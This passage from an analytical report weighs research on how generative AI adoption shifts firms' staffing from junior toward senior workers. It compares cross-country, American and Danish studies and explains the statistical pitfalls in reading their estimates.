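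Firms may also have reduced junior hiring before AI could do the work. In a separate model, Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that changing the number of staff is costly. A company that expects AI to take over a job in two years may therefore avoid hiring someone now whom it would have to dismiss later. This would explain why junior employment fell so soon after ChatGPT's release, even though automation usually takes longer to affect jobs. If companies overestimated AI, the fall might be temporary. But expecting AI to take over junior work doesn't give a firm a reason to employ more seniors.

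### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same firm, but each should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Where senior jobs should grow | When they should grow | Further evidence to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes junior tasks and the firm expands | In all occupations | As sales grow | No extra seniors at affiliates whose sales stayed flat |
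| Seniors check AI's output | In exposed occupations where software can't do the checking | As AI produces more | Job advertisements that mention more reviewing and approving |
| Specialists install AI | In computing and project management | Around adoption, then little more | No senior growth once the AI specialists are left out of the count |
| Seniors make more use of AI | In exposed occupations where they use it most | As their use rises | Usage records that show seniors ahead of juniors |
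| Firms expect AI to replace juniors | Nowhere | Never | Fewer junior advertisements, with the same tasks listed in them |

Chandar and Klein Teeselink already have much of the data needed to test these explanations, since their 1.25 billion job postings presumably describe duties as well as titles. Hosseini and Lichtinger used American job advertisements this way and found that tasks exposed to AI were disappearing from junior jobs at firms that adopted it, which favors displacement over expectations alone. For senior jobs, the most useful comparison would be between tasks such as reviewing and approving and tasks such as installing software. An easier check would be to leave AI specialists out of the senior count.

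Pay could help show whether demand for seniors rose at all. Schreiner and colleagues show in *Firm-level Technological Change and Skill Demand* that technology that favors skilled workers raises both their share of a firm's staff and their pay relative to other employees, and that other shocks cannot produce this combination. They found both changes at firms in Norway and Hungary that adopted new technologies. The gap between senior and junior pay should therefore widen at firms that adopt AI if AI makes them want more seniors, but not if seniors are only staying longer because other employers have stopped hiring.

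A constant pay gap would be harder to interpret, because large companies often have fixed pay scales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many young people they employed, with little change in pay. A wider gap would also change the decomposition, which assumes that pay stays the same. If adopters paid their seniors 2% more, seniors' task content would have risen by about 2 log points more than estimated from staff counts alone.

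## Comparing the result across countries

If generative AI changes what work firms need people to do, the junior share should fall in many kinds of economy. Business Standard reports a shift away from junior staff in numerous countries, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK. These three have different industries, labor laws and income levels, so a single local event is unlikely to explain the shift in all of them.

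The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* reports the pattern in "numerous" countries, which doesn't necessarily mean all 41. It names no countries and doesn't mention how many go against the pattern. A chart in the full paper showing the estimate and margin of error for each of the 41 countries would help readers compare them.

Junior employment losses run "somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies", according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg's report. This refers to the number of juniors, not their share of staff, and the two don't have to change together. For example, if a rich country's affiliates lose 4% of their juniors and gain 5.7% in seniors, while a poorer country's lose 2% and gain 7.7%, the gap between junior and senior growth is 9.7 percentage points in both. If both start with the same mix of staff, the junior share falls by about the same amount in each,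 even though the rich country loses twice the percentage of its juniors.

### Reading 41 separate estimates

If AI had no effect on the junior share in any country, a test at the 5% level would still have a 1 in 20 chance of showing one. Testing 41 countries would therefore produce about two false findings on average (41 × 0.05 = 2.05), typically one fall and one rise. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 88% (1 − 0.95⁴¹) and the chance of six or more would be under 2%, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for significant falls in a dozen countries.

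The tests aren't independent, however, because the same multinationals have offices in many of the countries. If one large company cut junior jobs worldwide for reasons of its own, the estimates would shift in every country where it has offices. The average number of false findings would still be two, but they would tend to occur together, with none in most samples and perhaps eight in an unlucky one. A common precaution is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each country's estimate then has to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant.

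Small samples also hide real effects. If AI lowered the junior share by exactly 1.9 points in every country, and each country's estimate had a standard error of 2 points, about seven of the 41 countries would still appear to have a rising junior share, and only about six would show a statistically significant fall. Those six would all show falls of more than 3.9 points, more than double the true effect, because smaller falls wouldn't be significant. A newspaper that listed only those six would exaggerate the effect in each of them and wrongly suggest that AI had no effect in the other 35.

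Averaging the 41 estimates cancels much of this noise. If the errors are independent, the average in the same example has a margin of error of only 0.6 points either way. But an average can hide opposite effects in different countries. A fall of 3.3 points in 30 countries and a rise of 2 points in the other 11 would also average out to a fall of 1.9 points.

The scatter of the estimates can tell these two cases apart:

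variance of estimates = variance due to chance + variance of true effects

If the effect is the same everywhere, the estimates vary only because of noise, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. In the mixed case, the standard deviation is about 3.1. Researchers who find this extra variation can use it to adjust each country's estimate toward the average, with larger adjustments for countries with less data. In the mixed case, an estimate of −6 becomes about −4.3 if its standard error is 2, and about −3 if its standard error is 4, as it might be for a small country.

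Comparing groups of countries is easier than judging them one at a time, but a difference between groups must still be fairly large to be detected. If each country's estimate has the same standard error of 2 points, the gap between the 21 richest countries and the 20 poorest would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Bloomberg's report gives no figures for "somewhat deeper", so it isn't clear whether the pattern is stronger than chance would produce.

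Comparisons across countries can also reflect differences that existed before AI adoption. Comparing affiliates within Brazil keeps a Brazilian slump from distorting the Brazilian estimate, but a comparison of Brazil with Britain has no similar safeguard. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, a study of national unemployment rates, found that unemployment in countries more exposed to AI was already moving differently from unemployment in less exposed countries before 2018, years before ChatGPT.

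### Two other international comparisons

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, applied the same analysis to the United States and the European Union. They used online résumé data from Revelio Labs for January 2021 to October 2025, and kept only firms with more than 500 positions in total and more than 300 in the region. That left 21.3 million position records for the US and 9.5 million for the EU. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. For each level of seniority, they compared exposed staff with the least exposed staff at the same firm in the same month, so that a bad month for the whole firm would cancel out.

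The table shows changes from October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, to October 2025. Entry level is the lowest rank, followed by junior and then associate.

| | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry-level staff, all occupations | −8.1% | −8.6% |
| Junior staff, all occupations | −6.4% | −7.2% |
| Associates, all occupations | +17.2% | +10.3% |
| Entry-level staff, most exposed fifth of occupations relative to least exposed | −3.2% | −3.1% |
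| Junior staff, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed | −4.0% | −5.3% |

Only the bottom two rows relate to AI, and they are nearly the same in both regions. Bagnoli and colleagues conclude that neither region is clearly suffering more disruption than the other.

The regions differed more for senior staff. In Europe, employment of directors in the most exposed occupations rose about 4% relative to those in the least exposed, while in the US there was no clear change. Employment of top executives showed no clear change in either region. These results don't contradict the growth in senior employment across 41 countries, because the study's method would miss growth shared by all occupations. If a firm hired 7% more directors in every occupation, the comparison would show no difference.

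The results are less uniform within single occupations. Among customer service representatives, the two lowest ranks shrank in both Europe and America, but associates, the next rank up, grew in Europe and showed no clear trend in America. A national average would hide this pattern.

The study measures exposure to AI, not adoption, and Bagnoli and colleagues don't present its estimates as causal effects of AI. Their exposure score is also unusual because it is based on the tone of news coverage about the tasks in each job. They first tried it on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, where junior employment fell by 10.5 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. With a more widely used score, the gap was 3.9 points. They chose the news-based score partly because the declines followed its exposure ranking so closely, which makes a large gap more likely in the main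 results too. The choice matters less for the comparison between regions, since they used the same score on both sides of the Atlantic.

The results for the US and Europe are oddly similar. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of workers and firms to document large differences in AI adoption between the US and Europe, and among European countries. If adoption drives the loss of junior jobs, places that adopt more AI should lose more of those jobs. The very large firms in the résumé data may adopt AI at similar rates everywhere. This is plausible because many of them operate in both regions, and Bick and colleagues attribute an important share of the adoption gaps to the kinds of firms and workers each country has. Alternatively, European firms may use AI less but react more strongly to it. Something other than AI could also be reducing the number of AI-exposed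 junior jobs in both regions.

*Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026), from Georgia State University, uses 77.8 million job postings from 186 countries between 2021 and 2025 to study ChatGPT's effect on hiring demand. The unit of analysis seems to be a firm in one country, with more than 37,000 such firm-country pairs. With data in this form, a researcher can compare the same company's postings in two countries, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare different companies' offices in one country.

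The job-data company LinkUp's announcement of the Georgia State study describes the data but gives no results, so the study can't yet support or weaken the 41-country finding. The data includes about 2,100 postings per pair, or 35 a month, which is enough for a rough trend. But the 37,000 pairs are spread over 186 countries, an average of only about 200 each, and large economies surely account for most of them, so the study will be weak on smaller countries. Testing each country separately would also be expected to produce about nine false findings. Because postings count openings rather than staff, the study could show a fall in junior recruitment without showing whether firms employ fewer juniors.

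### Why richer countries might lose more junior jobs

The simplest explanation is that richer countries have a larger share of jobs that AI can do. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 6% in exposed occupations and has no effect elsewhere. A country where 60% of juniors work in exposed occupations loses 3.6% of its junior employment, and a country where 35% do loses 2.1%, even though the effect within exposed occupations is the same in both.

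Exposure to AI rises with national income. eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, carries an analysis of 25 countries with 3.5 billion people. The analysis suggests that AI will change jobs more slowly in developing countries, especially the poorest, than in rich ones. A country with many roofers and few payroll clerks has less work that a chatbot could do. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports that highly paid white-collar occupations are the most exposed, and that studies of Latin America confirm this. According to IE University, workers in formal jobs also appear more exposed than those in informal jobs, which fall outside official registration and labor law.

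But exposure explains less in a sample of foreign affiliates than it would in a whole economy. A multinational's finance office in São Paulo probably employs much the same occupations as its London one, and neither includes jobs with little exposure to AI, such as roofing. To test this explanation, researchers could reweight the data so that every country's affiliates have the same mix of occupations, then see how much of the gradient remains.

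Better digital infrastructure might also let firms use AI more intensively. The Milken Institute found a strong connection between how deeply a country's firms integrate AI and how mature its institutions and financial system are. In emerging markets, a survey available through eTrade for all found that a few firms were experimenting with AI and the rest were slow to adopt it. A yes-or-no measure of adoption doesn't capture how intensively firms use AI, because an office with a few chatbot accounts counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI.

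However, a country's income alone is a poor predictor of how much its workers use AI. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 70% of workers in Ireland use AI at work more than once a month, compared with 43% in the United States and 18% in Japan, all of them rich countries. Japan is therefore a useful test of whether intensity of use explains the gradient. If it does, junior job losses there should be small despite the country's wealth.

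An earlier study by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey seems to conflict with the newer paper's finding that junior losses are deeper in more digitized economies. It looked at job postings in 39 countries, and King's College London reports that postings for occupations with many tasks exposed to AI fell by 6.1% on average after ChatGPT's release, but fell less in countries with stronger digital infrastructure. Both findings can be true, because the earlier figure covers postings at every rank. For example, an occupation might have 50 junior and 50 senior postings in each of two countries. If junior postings fall by 20% and senior postings rise by 12% in the more digitized country, its total falls from 100 to 96. If junior postings fall by 12% and senior postings don't change in the other country, its total falls to 94. The more digitized country then loses more junior postings but fewer overall.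 The studies also measure different things, since the earlier one follows exposed occupations at employers in general and the newer one follows affiliates of companies that adopted AI.

Higher wages are another possible explanation, because replacing a junior saves more money where juniors are paid more. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that firms that replaced paid labor with AI got the work done for 4–5% of the cost. If pay in another country were only a fifth as high, AI would still cost just a fifth to a quarter as much as labor there. Wage differences would then hardly affect the decision to replace workers, at least for work that AI can take over completely.

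Wages matter more once a firm has to pay for adapting its systems and checking AI's results. Suppose this costs $40,000 a year and AI does the work of two juniors. A firm that would pay $50,000 for each junior saves $60,000, while one that would pay $10,000 loses $20,000 and will probably keep both people. Some British evidence fits this. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) reports that employment fell most at high-paying firms and in professional occupations, while lower-paid sectors were largely unaffected. But high-paying firms also employ more people in exposed jobs, so the exposure explanation fits the British pattern equally well.

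Employment protection could influence the result through hiring. In the study of 39 countries, job postings fell more where laws made dismissal harder. King's College London suggests that firms hesitate to hire someone they may struggle to dismiss if AI can later do the job. Such caution mostly affects new recruits, so juniors would suffer most. Still, this is a weak explanation for differences between richer and poorer countries, because rich countries don't always have strict protection. The United States, for example, makes dismissal easy. Bagnoli and colleagues found similar losses there and in Europe, which suggests that dismissal law makes little difference at very large firms.

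Multinationals could also create the gradient by moving junior work from rich countries to cheaper ones. Raymond and Dillon found no such move to India, but they studied technical hiring, and bookkeeping or customer support may be easier to relocate.

Finally, the gradient may result from uneven coverage in the records. Online profiles cover only part of the workforce, and that part is probably smaller and more privileged in poorer countries. Coverage also varies among rich countries. The data in the US–EU study contain about 13 position records per 100 employed people in the US and about five per 100 in the EU, partly because the study keeps only large firms. If the juniors with profiles in Brazil are mostly graduates with good English, and multinationals would stop hiring such people last, Brazilian losses will look smaller than they are. Researchers could test this by comparing the records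 with official employment counts in each country, by rank or at least by age, and checking whether the gradient remains among countries with good coverage.

These explanations will be hard to separate with country-level data from only 41 countries, because rich countries tend to have exposed jobs, fast networks, high wages and many online profiles all at once. Comparisons within a country, such as between high-wage and low-wage cities in Brazil, are more promising because the labor law is the same.

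### What a middle-income country can infer

The tilt toward senior staff in the 41-country study doesn't appear to be confined to the richest economies. A labor ministry in a middle-income country with many foreign-owned offices doing finance, software or customer support could sensibly look for it there first.

A ministry shouldn't apply the study's average figures to its country's whole workforce, because the study compares foreign affiliates. In a hypothetical country with 50 million workers, 2 million might work at foreign affiliates. If 40% of those 2 million are junior, and a quarter of the juniors work at companies that have adopted AI, a 3% fall in that group's employment is 6,000 jobs out of 200,000, or about one job in 8,000 nationwide. Domestic firms might respond quite differently, and the study is of little use for estimating effects on street traders or unregistered workshops.

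A job loss that is small nationally can still matter a lot to graduates. College enrollment worldwide rose from 14% in 1990 to 42% in 2022, according to the World Bank, and stable white-collar jobs for graduates are especially scarce in developing economies. If multinationals' offices provide a large share of the good first jobs, losing 6,000 of them would be noticeable in the capital city, even though it would not visibly change the national unemployment rate.

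Poorer countries may still be at risk even though their losses are shallower. AI may have arrived there later or in a weaker form, in which case the losses would deepen as its use spreads. Holding back broadband or cloud computing to protect junior jobs would be an even bigger mistake than assuming these countries are safe. The gradient doesn't show that digitization causes the losses, and in the study of 39 countries, postings held up better where digital infrastructure was strong.

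A ministry with payroll or social security records could produce a better estimate than any of these international ones. It could track junior and senior staff at foreign-owned and domestic firms each month, including the many people who have no online profile. It would need a measure of rank, such as job codes or pay bands, and a survey question on whether and when each firm began using AI.

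## Checking the result against other studies of firms that adopted AI

If AI shifts firms toward senior staff, studies of other firms using other data should find the same shift. Four studies allow this check because they identify firms or workplaces that adopted AI and then track their staff. Two use online work profiles and two use Danish administrative records. They largely support the 41-country study's finding on seniority, but their findings on total employment conflict with that study and with one another.

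### Evidence from online work profiles

The May 2026 version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper covers 281,111 American firms up to early 2025. Its simplest analysis compares the 10,433 firms that ever advertised for someone to introduce generative AI with all the others. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change.

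This comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if its first AI advertisement appeared in 2025. Judging by the monthly number of new adopters, more than a third of these firms had not yet placed an AI advertisement when the gap reached 9%. Some may have used AI before advertising, or hired fewer juniors because they expected to use it. But the early decline could also mean that firms of this type were cutting junior jobs for another reason.

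Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also line firms up by the date of their first AI advertisement. In this event study, adopters and other firms don't differ significantly in the eight quarters before adoption. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters afterward and is 8% lower after eight quarters, while senior employment shows no comparable fall. A comparison of juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter again shows junior employment falling by about 9%.

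The losses were largest in jobs that AI can do. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by roughly 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to those with little exposure, beyond any such change at other firms. The same measure kept rising for seniors. Employment fell more for juniors from mid-ranking universities than for those from the most or least prestigious ones.

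Adopters reduced their junior staff by hiring less. Relative to other firms, they hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the fall in hiring at about 80%, because they measure it against an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter. That average seems to cover all firms, and adopters are much larger than most. An adopter hires about 15 juniors a quarter, so a fall of 4.0 is about 27%. The lower figure also fits the staff counts. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

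The main weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. About 24% of adopters are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms, and technology companies hired heavily after the pandemic before cutting back. The relative fall in junior employment remains after Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for separate junior and senior trends in each industry. Because interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, they also tested whether adopters had reacted more strongly than other firms to earlier surprises in monetary policy, and found no sign of this. But these tests can't rule out firm-specific strategies, such as a plan to run a leaner company by both buying AI and hiring fewer graduates.

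Raymond and Dillon deal with this problem better. All 5,414 multinationals in their sample were already GitHub customers when Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. At companies of this size, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve such a tool before programmers can install it. They already meet to review the GitHub contract on a date set in advance, so approving Copilot then takes less effort. Although companies with early review dates were larger, their staff and hiring rates before the launch were similar to those of companies with late dates, so the date works somewhat like a lottery for early adoption.

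In the months before a review, about 4% of the companies without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after the review, companies were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than if they had still been waiting for the review. Their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower, a statistically significant difference.

The more widely quoted fall of 29% is the instrumented estimate for quarterly hiring at companies that adopted AI because of the review. Its 95% range runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. Because that range includes zero, the evidence that hiring fell comes from the 7.6% figure, and the 29% is only a rough estimate of how much hiring fell at adopters.

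To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how much of each role consisted of writing, testing, explaining and debugging code. Claude worked from descriptions of positions that began before Copilot's launch, and its estimates ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers. Junior hiring fell in the four roles with the most coding, and the estimates for the other four were positive. Neither the amount of coding nor junior rank predicted a fall in hiring by itself. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced juniors' share of new hires from 57% to 45% in the four roles with the most coding and raised it from 54% to 68% in the other four.

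Raymond and Dillon's finding of no change in total technical staff is weaker than it sounds. They estimate that having a review reduced staff by 1.6%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Dividing by the 19-point rise in adoption gives a fall of about 8% at companies that adopted AI because of the review, with a range of roughly −23% to +10%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the 19 points. Raymond and Dillon also calculate that the hiring shortfall would take about two years to produce a detectable gap in staff numbers, and their estimate covers only one year.

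Their study is also narrow, covering one product, GitHub Copilot, at large companies, mostly before AI agents could carry out whole programming tasks. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot reduces hiring does little to promote it. Technical hiring at these companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, which happens to be the same figure as the estimated effect of Copilot. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot. They reach the top of the range by assuming that companies that bought Copilot without waiting for a review responded in the same way as those that adopted it because of one.

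### Two answers from Denmark

Two teams have linked Denmark's monthly employee records to surveys about AI and reached different conclusions.

Bonin and colleagues use an official survey of firms' technology use. The EU's statistical office dropped its questions about AI in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so the researchers can identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. That year, 15% of surveyed firms used it, compared with 43% in 2025. The researchers estimate a growth path for each firm from its employment in 2021 and 2022, extend that path, and measure how far the firm falls short of it. They compare adopters' shortfalls with those of firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

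The shortfall averaged 11% by late 2025, but adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees were about 15% behind their earlier path, while larger adopters were still on theirs. Among small firms, the fastest-growing adopters kept up with the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the gap appeared at firms with median or slower growth, so a few collapsing companies don't explain the result.

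At firms that adopted AI, employment fell 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below trend in others, with a sharper fall among young, university-educated workers. Firms adjusted by hiring fewer people, so the number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend. Wages stayed on trend. Large adopters kept their total staff on trend but shifted away from exposed occupations.

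Bonin and colleagues say they don't claim to have found a causal effect, since a firm's broader strategy may determine both its use of AI and its staffing. Their method also assumes that each firm would have kept growing as it did in 2021 and 2022, two unusual years after the pandemic. Adopters and other firms followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but this only weakly supports the assumption because the researchers fitted the trends to those same years.

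Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers instead. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied in late 2024. They worked in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and teaching. The workers reported that about 43% of employers encouraged staff to use AI chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with the rest, before and after ChatGPT's release, using records that run to December 2024.

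They found no difference in how employment or hiring changed, including for people early in their careers. For earnings and recorded hours, they can rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Early-career employment in exposed occupations did decline in Denmark, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the decline, which weakens the case that adoption caused it.

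The paper is a revision of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which circulated in 2025, and it still finds near-zero effects on earnings and hours. The new title reflects its argument that a lot has changed inside workplaces without yet affecting pay or hours. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the tools even where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17% where employers did. Roughly a third of new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to raise average earnings among users.

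People in both groups use AI, which weakens this comparison. At workplaces without encouragement, training or a company chatbot, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work, and 7% did so daily. Where employers provided all three, the figures were 93% and 28%. If daily use by everyone would reduce a workplace's staff by 10%, and the effect is proportional to the share of daily users, the 21-point difference in daily use would produce a staffing gap of only 2.1%.

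The different end dates don't fully explain why the two Danish studies disagree, because the gap that Bonin and colleagues measure had already reached 6% after two years. Their adopters started when most other firms did not yet use AI, so their comparison group probably contains fewer AI users. Measuring each firm against its own trend could also change the results substantially.

### How far the studies agree about seniority

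The table sets the four studies beside the 41-country study, whose percentages for juniors and seniors come from Business Standard.

| Study | Sign of adoption | Comparison | Data end | Junior or early-career workers | Senior workers | All staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* | Job advertisements involving AI use | Similar affiliates of companies without AI | March 2026 | −3% | +6.7% | Modest growth, suggestive |
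| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Job advertisements for people to introduce AI | Other American firms | Early 2025 | −8% to −9% | No break in trend | About −4% implied |
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot licenses | Companies still waiting for a contract review | June 2025 | Hiring of junior software engineers −40% | No clear change in hiring | No detectable change in technical staff |
| Bonin and colleagues | Firm first reports AI use in 2023 | Firm's earlier path, then firms without AI | Late 2025 | Sharper fall among young graduates | No result by rank | −11% |
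| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | Workplaces that don't | December 2024 | No change | No result by rank | No change |

In the three studies that classify jobs by rank, juniors do worse than seniors. In the two that measure staff numbers, the junior share also falls by a similar amount. Juniors make up 41% of staff at the AI-adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study. If their number falls by 9% and the number of seniors doesn't change, the junior share falls by 2.3 percentage points, to 38.7%. The 41-country study reports a fall of 1.9 points.

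But these similar falls have different sources. The fall in the American data comes entirely from firms having fewer juniors, while about two-thirds of the fall in the 41-country data comes from firms having more seniors. This matters to someone looking for a first job, because adopters in the American data employ 9% fewer juniors than they otherwise would, compared with only 3% fewer in the 41-country data.

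The studies' agreement is also narrower than it appears in the table. Raymond and Dillon found a shift away from juniors only in roles with a lot of coding, not across technical roles generally. A multinational whose juniors mostly do other work might therefore show no shift toward seniors.

The three studies are also not fully independent. Raymond and Dillon, like Hosseini and Lichtinger, take their staff records from Revelio Labs, and the 41-country records most likely come from online profiles too. If young people at firms with AI had become slower to create profiles, all three studies could show a false fall in junior employment. The Danish records don't have this problem, and the two Danish studies disagree about young workers. A fault in the profiles would distort Raymond and Dillon's result only if it happened to follow the dates of GitHub contract reviews. Their result is therefore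 the strongest support for the idea that AI reduces demand for junior workers, but only for programmers.

Job advertisements provide some evidence that doesn't depend on profiles. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses 34.8 million advertisements from American listed companies. It measures a company's exposure by how closely its share price moves with the use of AI agents across the economy. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. The difference was concentrated in jobs below senior level and was not statistically significant for senior jobs. However, share prices reflect investors' guesses about AI, and a company can be exposed because its competitors use agents.

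### Why the studies disagree about total employment

Estimates of the effect on total employment range from modest growth to a fall of 11%. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. But in most of these studies, firms adjusted employment through hiring. Executives would presumably remember laying people off because of AI, but they may not know how many more people they would have hired without it.

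Firm size explains a good deal of the disagreement between the studies. The Danish comparison of small and large adopters is especially useful here because Bonin and colleagues measured both groups in the same way. The companies in Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study average 8,284 employees, and the affiliates in the 41-country study all belong to multinationals. For large companies, the results are no departure from trend in Denmark, no detectable change in the Copilot study and modest growth across the 41 countries. The differences between these results could easily fall within their margins of error.

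The implied fall of about 4% at the adopters Hosseini and Lichtinger studied fits too, since those firms average 546 employees. But the two researchers' main result holds when they add back the roughly 800 largest firms they had left out. Size can't explain everything, though. Many of the American adopters that Kharazian and colleagues studied were young, venture-backed companies, and those that spent heavily on AI grew.

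Small firms might shrink because AI lets them serve their existing customers with fewer people, but they can't easily win more. Large firms may have a backlog of projects for employees to work on in the time AI saves. The Danish survey fits this explanation only loosely, because about half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. That suggests many weren't saving much on labor.

Slower hiring takes a while to reduce staff numbers, so the time since adoption helps explain why some studies find a fall and others find no effect. Raymond and Dillon look one year ahead, and Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop two years after ChatGPT's release, when many employers had probably only recently begun to encourage chatbots. At the Danish firms that adopted in 2023, slower hiring had almost three years to affect staff numbers. But time doesn't explain the growth in the 41-country study.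 Its data run later than those of the other four studies, so slower hiring had longer to reduce staff, at least at the early adopters.

The type of AI may matter as well. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, exposure to AI use in general had no statistically significant relation to later job advertisements once the analysis accounted for agents. If agents have a stronger effect on hiring, results from 2023 and 2024 may be of little use for understanding firms adopting AI now.

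Differences between countries are a less convincing explanation, because the two Danish studies disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard also describe hiring and firing costs in Denmark as low and similar to those in the United States, so labor law is unlikely to explain why the Danish and American results differ. Which of a company's offices the researchers count may matter more. Raymond and Dillon count technical staff worldwide, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink look at foreign affiliates. A company that adds staff abroad and cuts the same number at home would show growth in its foreign affiliates but no change in its worldwide count.

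Raymond and Dillon showed that method alone can reverse the result by running simpler comparisons on their own data. When they compared companies that eventually bought Copilot with those that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% but their technical staff rose by 6.7%. Adopters had hired unusually heavily in 2021. Their hiring then fell, but most of the people stayed, so the number of staff remained higher than before. The same comparison could therefore lead someone to conclude that AI creates jobs or that it does the opposite, depending on whether they looked only at staff or only at hiring.

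A study that measures each firm against its earlier trend can err in the opposite direction from one that only compares staff numbers before and after adoption. In a hypothetical example, two firms each have 100 employees at the start of 2021, and AI has no effect on either. The firm that later adopts AI grows by 6% a year for two years and then by 2% a year for three. The other firm grows by 2% a year throughout. By the end of 2025, the adopter has 119.2 employees and the other firm has 110.4.

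| Method | Calculation | Apparent effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare growth since the start of 2021 | 119.2 ÷ 110.4 | +8% |
| Compare growth since the end of 2022 | 1.061 ÷ 1.061 | 0% |
| Compare each firm with its 2021–22 trend | 119.2 ÷ 133.8 | −11% |

The adopter would have employed 133.8 people if it had kept growing by 6% a year. The other firm stays exactly on its trend, so the whole 11% appears as a loss at the adopter. The adopter's employment has grown every year, and it seems to have lost jobs only because an earlier boom ended.

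The end of a hiring boom could explain Bonin and colleagues' result if Danish adopters had grown unusually fast in 2021 and 2022. Two findings count against this explanation. The gap is much larger in exposed occupations than in others, and large adopters show no gap, although a boom would probably have reached them too. However, exposed occupations include programming, where hiring boomed in many countries in 2021. If small adopters and non-adopters grew at about the same rate before 2023, the end of a boom is an unlikely explanation.

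The growth in senior employment in the 41-country study could also come from a trend that began before AI adoption. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's regressions, senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms for seven years before ChatGPT's release. They treat this as a trend unrelated to AI and find no growth beyond it afterward. The trend is weaker in their simple averages, where large firms count for more. If multinationals with AI had also been adding senior staff faster than others for years, the growth would look like an effect of AI in any comparison that didn't remove the trend. Looking at foreign affiliates wouldn't necessarily help, since a company may have been adding senior staff in all its offices.

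The pre-adoption estimates in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* are therefore the best place to check the growth claim, if they cover senior employment separately from the junior share. If senior employment was already rising relative to control affiliates before adoption, the 41-country and American results may agree. In that case, adopters would employ fewer juniors because of AI, but more seniors because of a trend that began before they adopted it.

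Danish records could test the role of size by comparing multinationals' small Danish offices, such as those with 60 employees, with independent firms of the same size. If the multinationals' offices kept to their earlier trend while the independent firms fell behind, the 41-country and Danish results would be compatible. If those offices also fell behind, the results would conflict for the kind of workplace that Chandar and Klein Teeselink studied.

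## Checking the result against jobs data and rival explanations

Most studies of AI and employment compare more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, without observing which firms use AI. They can therefore use payroll records and official statistics, which don't depend on what people write in their online profiles.

Klein Teeselink, who has used both methods, explained the exposure-score method to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He starts from other researchers' ratings of whether AI could cut the time a task takes by about half. An occupation's exposure score is the share of its tasks that AI could speed up this much, and a firm's score is the average across its workers.

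### Why the two methods can disagree

Suppose an exposed occupation has 1,000 juniors, 300 at firms that adopt AI and 700 at other firms. The adopters cut their juniors by 10%, or 30 people, and employment in unexposed occupations doesn't change. Each method's result then depends on how the other firms respond.

| Response of other firms | Adopters' juniors relative to other firms' | Juniors in the exposed occupation relative to unexposed ones |
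| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | −10% | −3% |
| They hire the 30 people | −14% | 0% |
| They expect AI to do the work soon and also cut 10% | 0% | −10% |

A study of adopters can therefore find a large effect where a study of occupations finds none, or the reverse, even if neither is mistaken. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list such reactions by other firms among the weaknesses of adoption studies, along with poor measurement and the fact that firms choose whether to adopt. Exposure studies, in contrast, miss any effect that AI has equally on all occupations.

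### American payroll records

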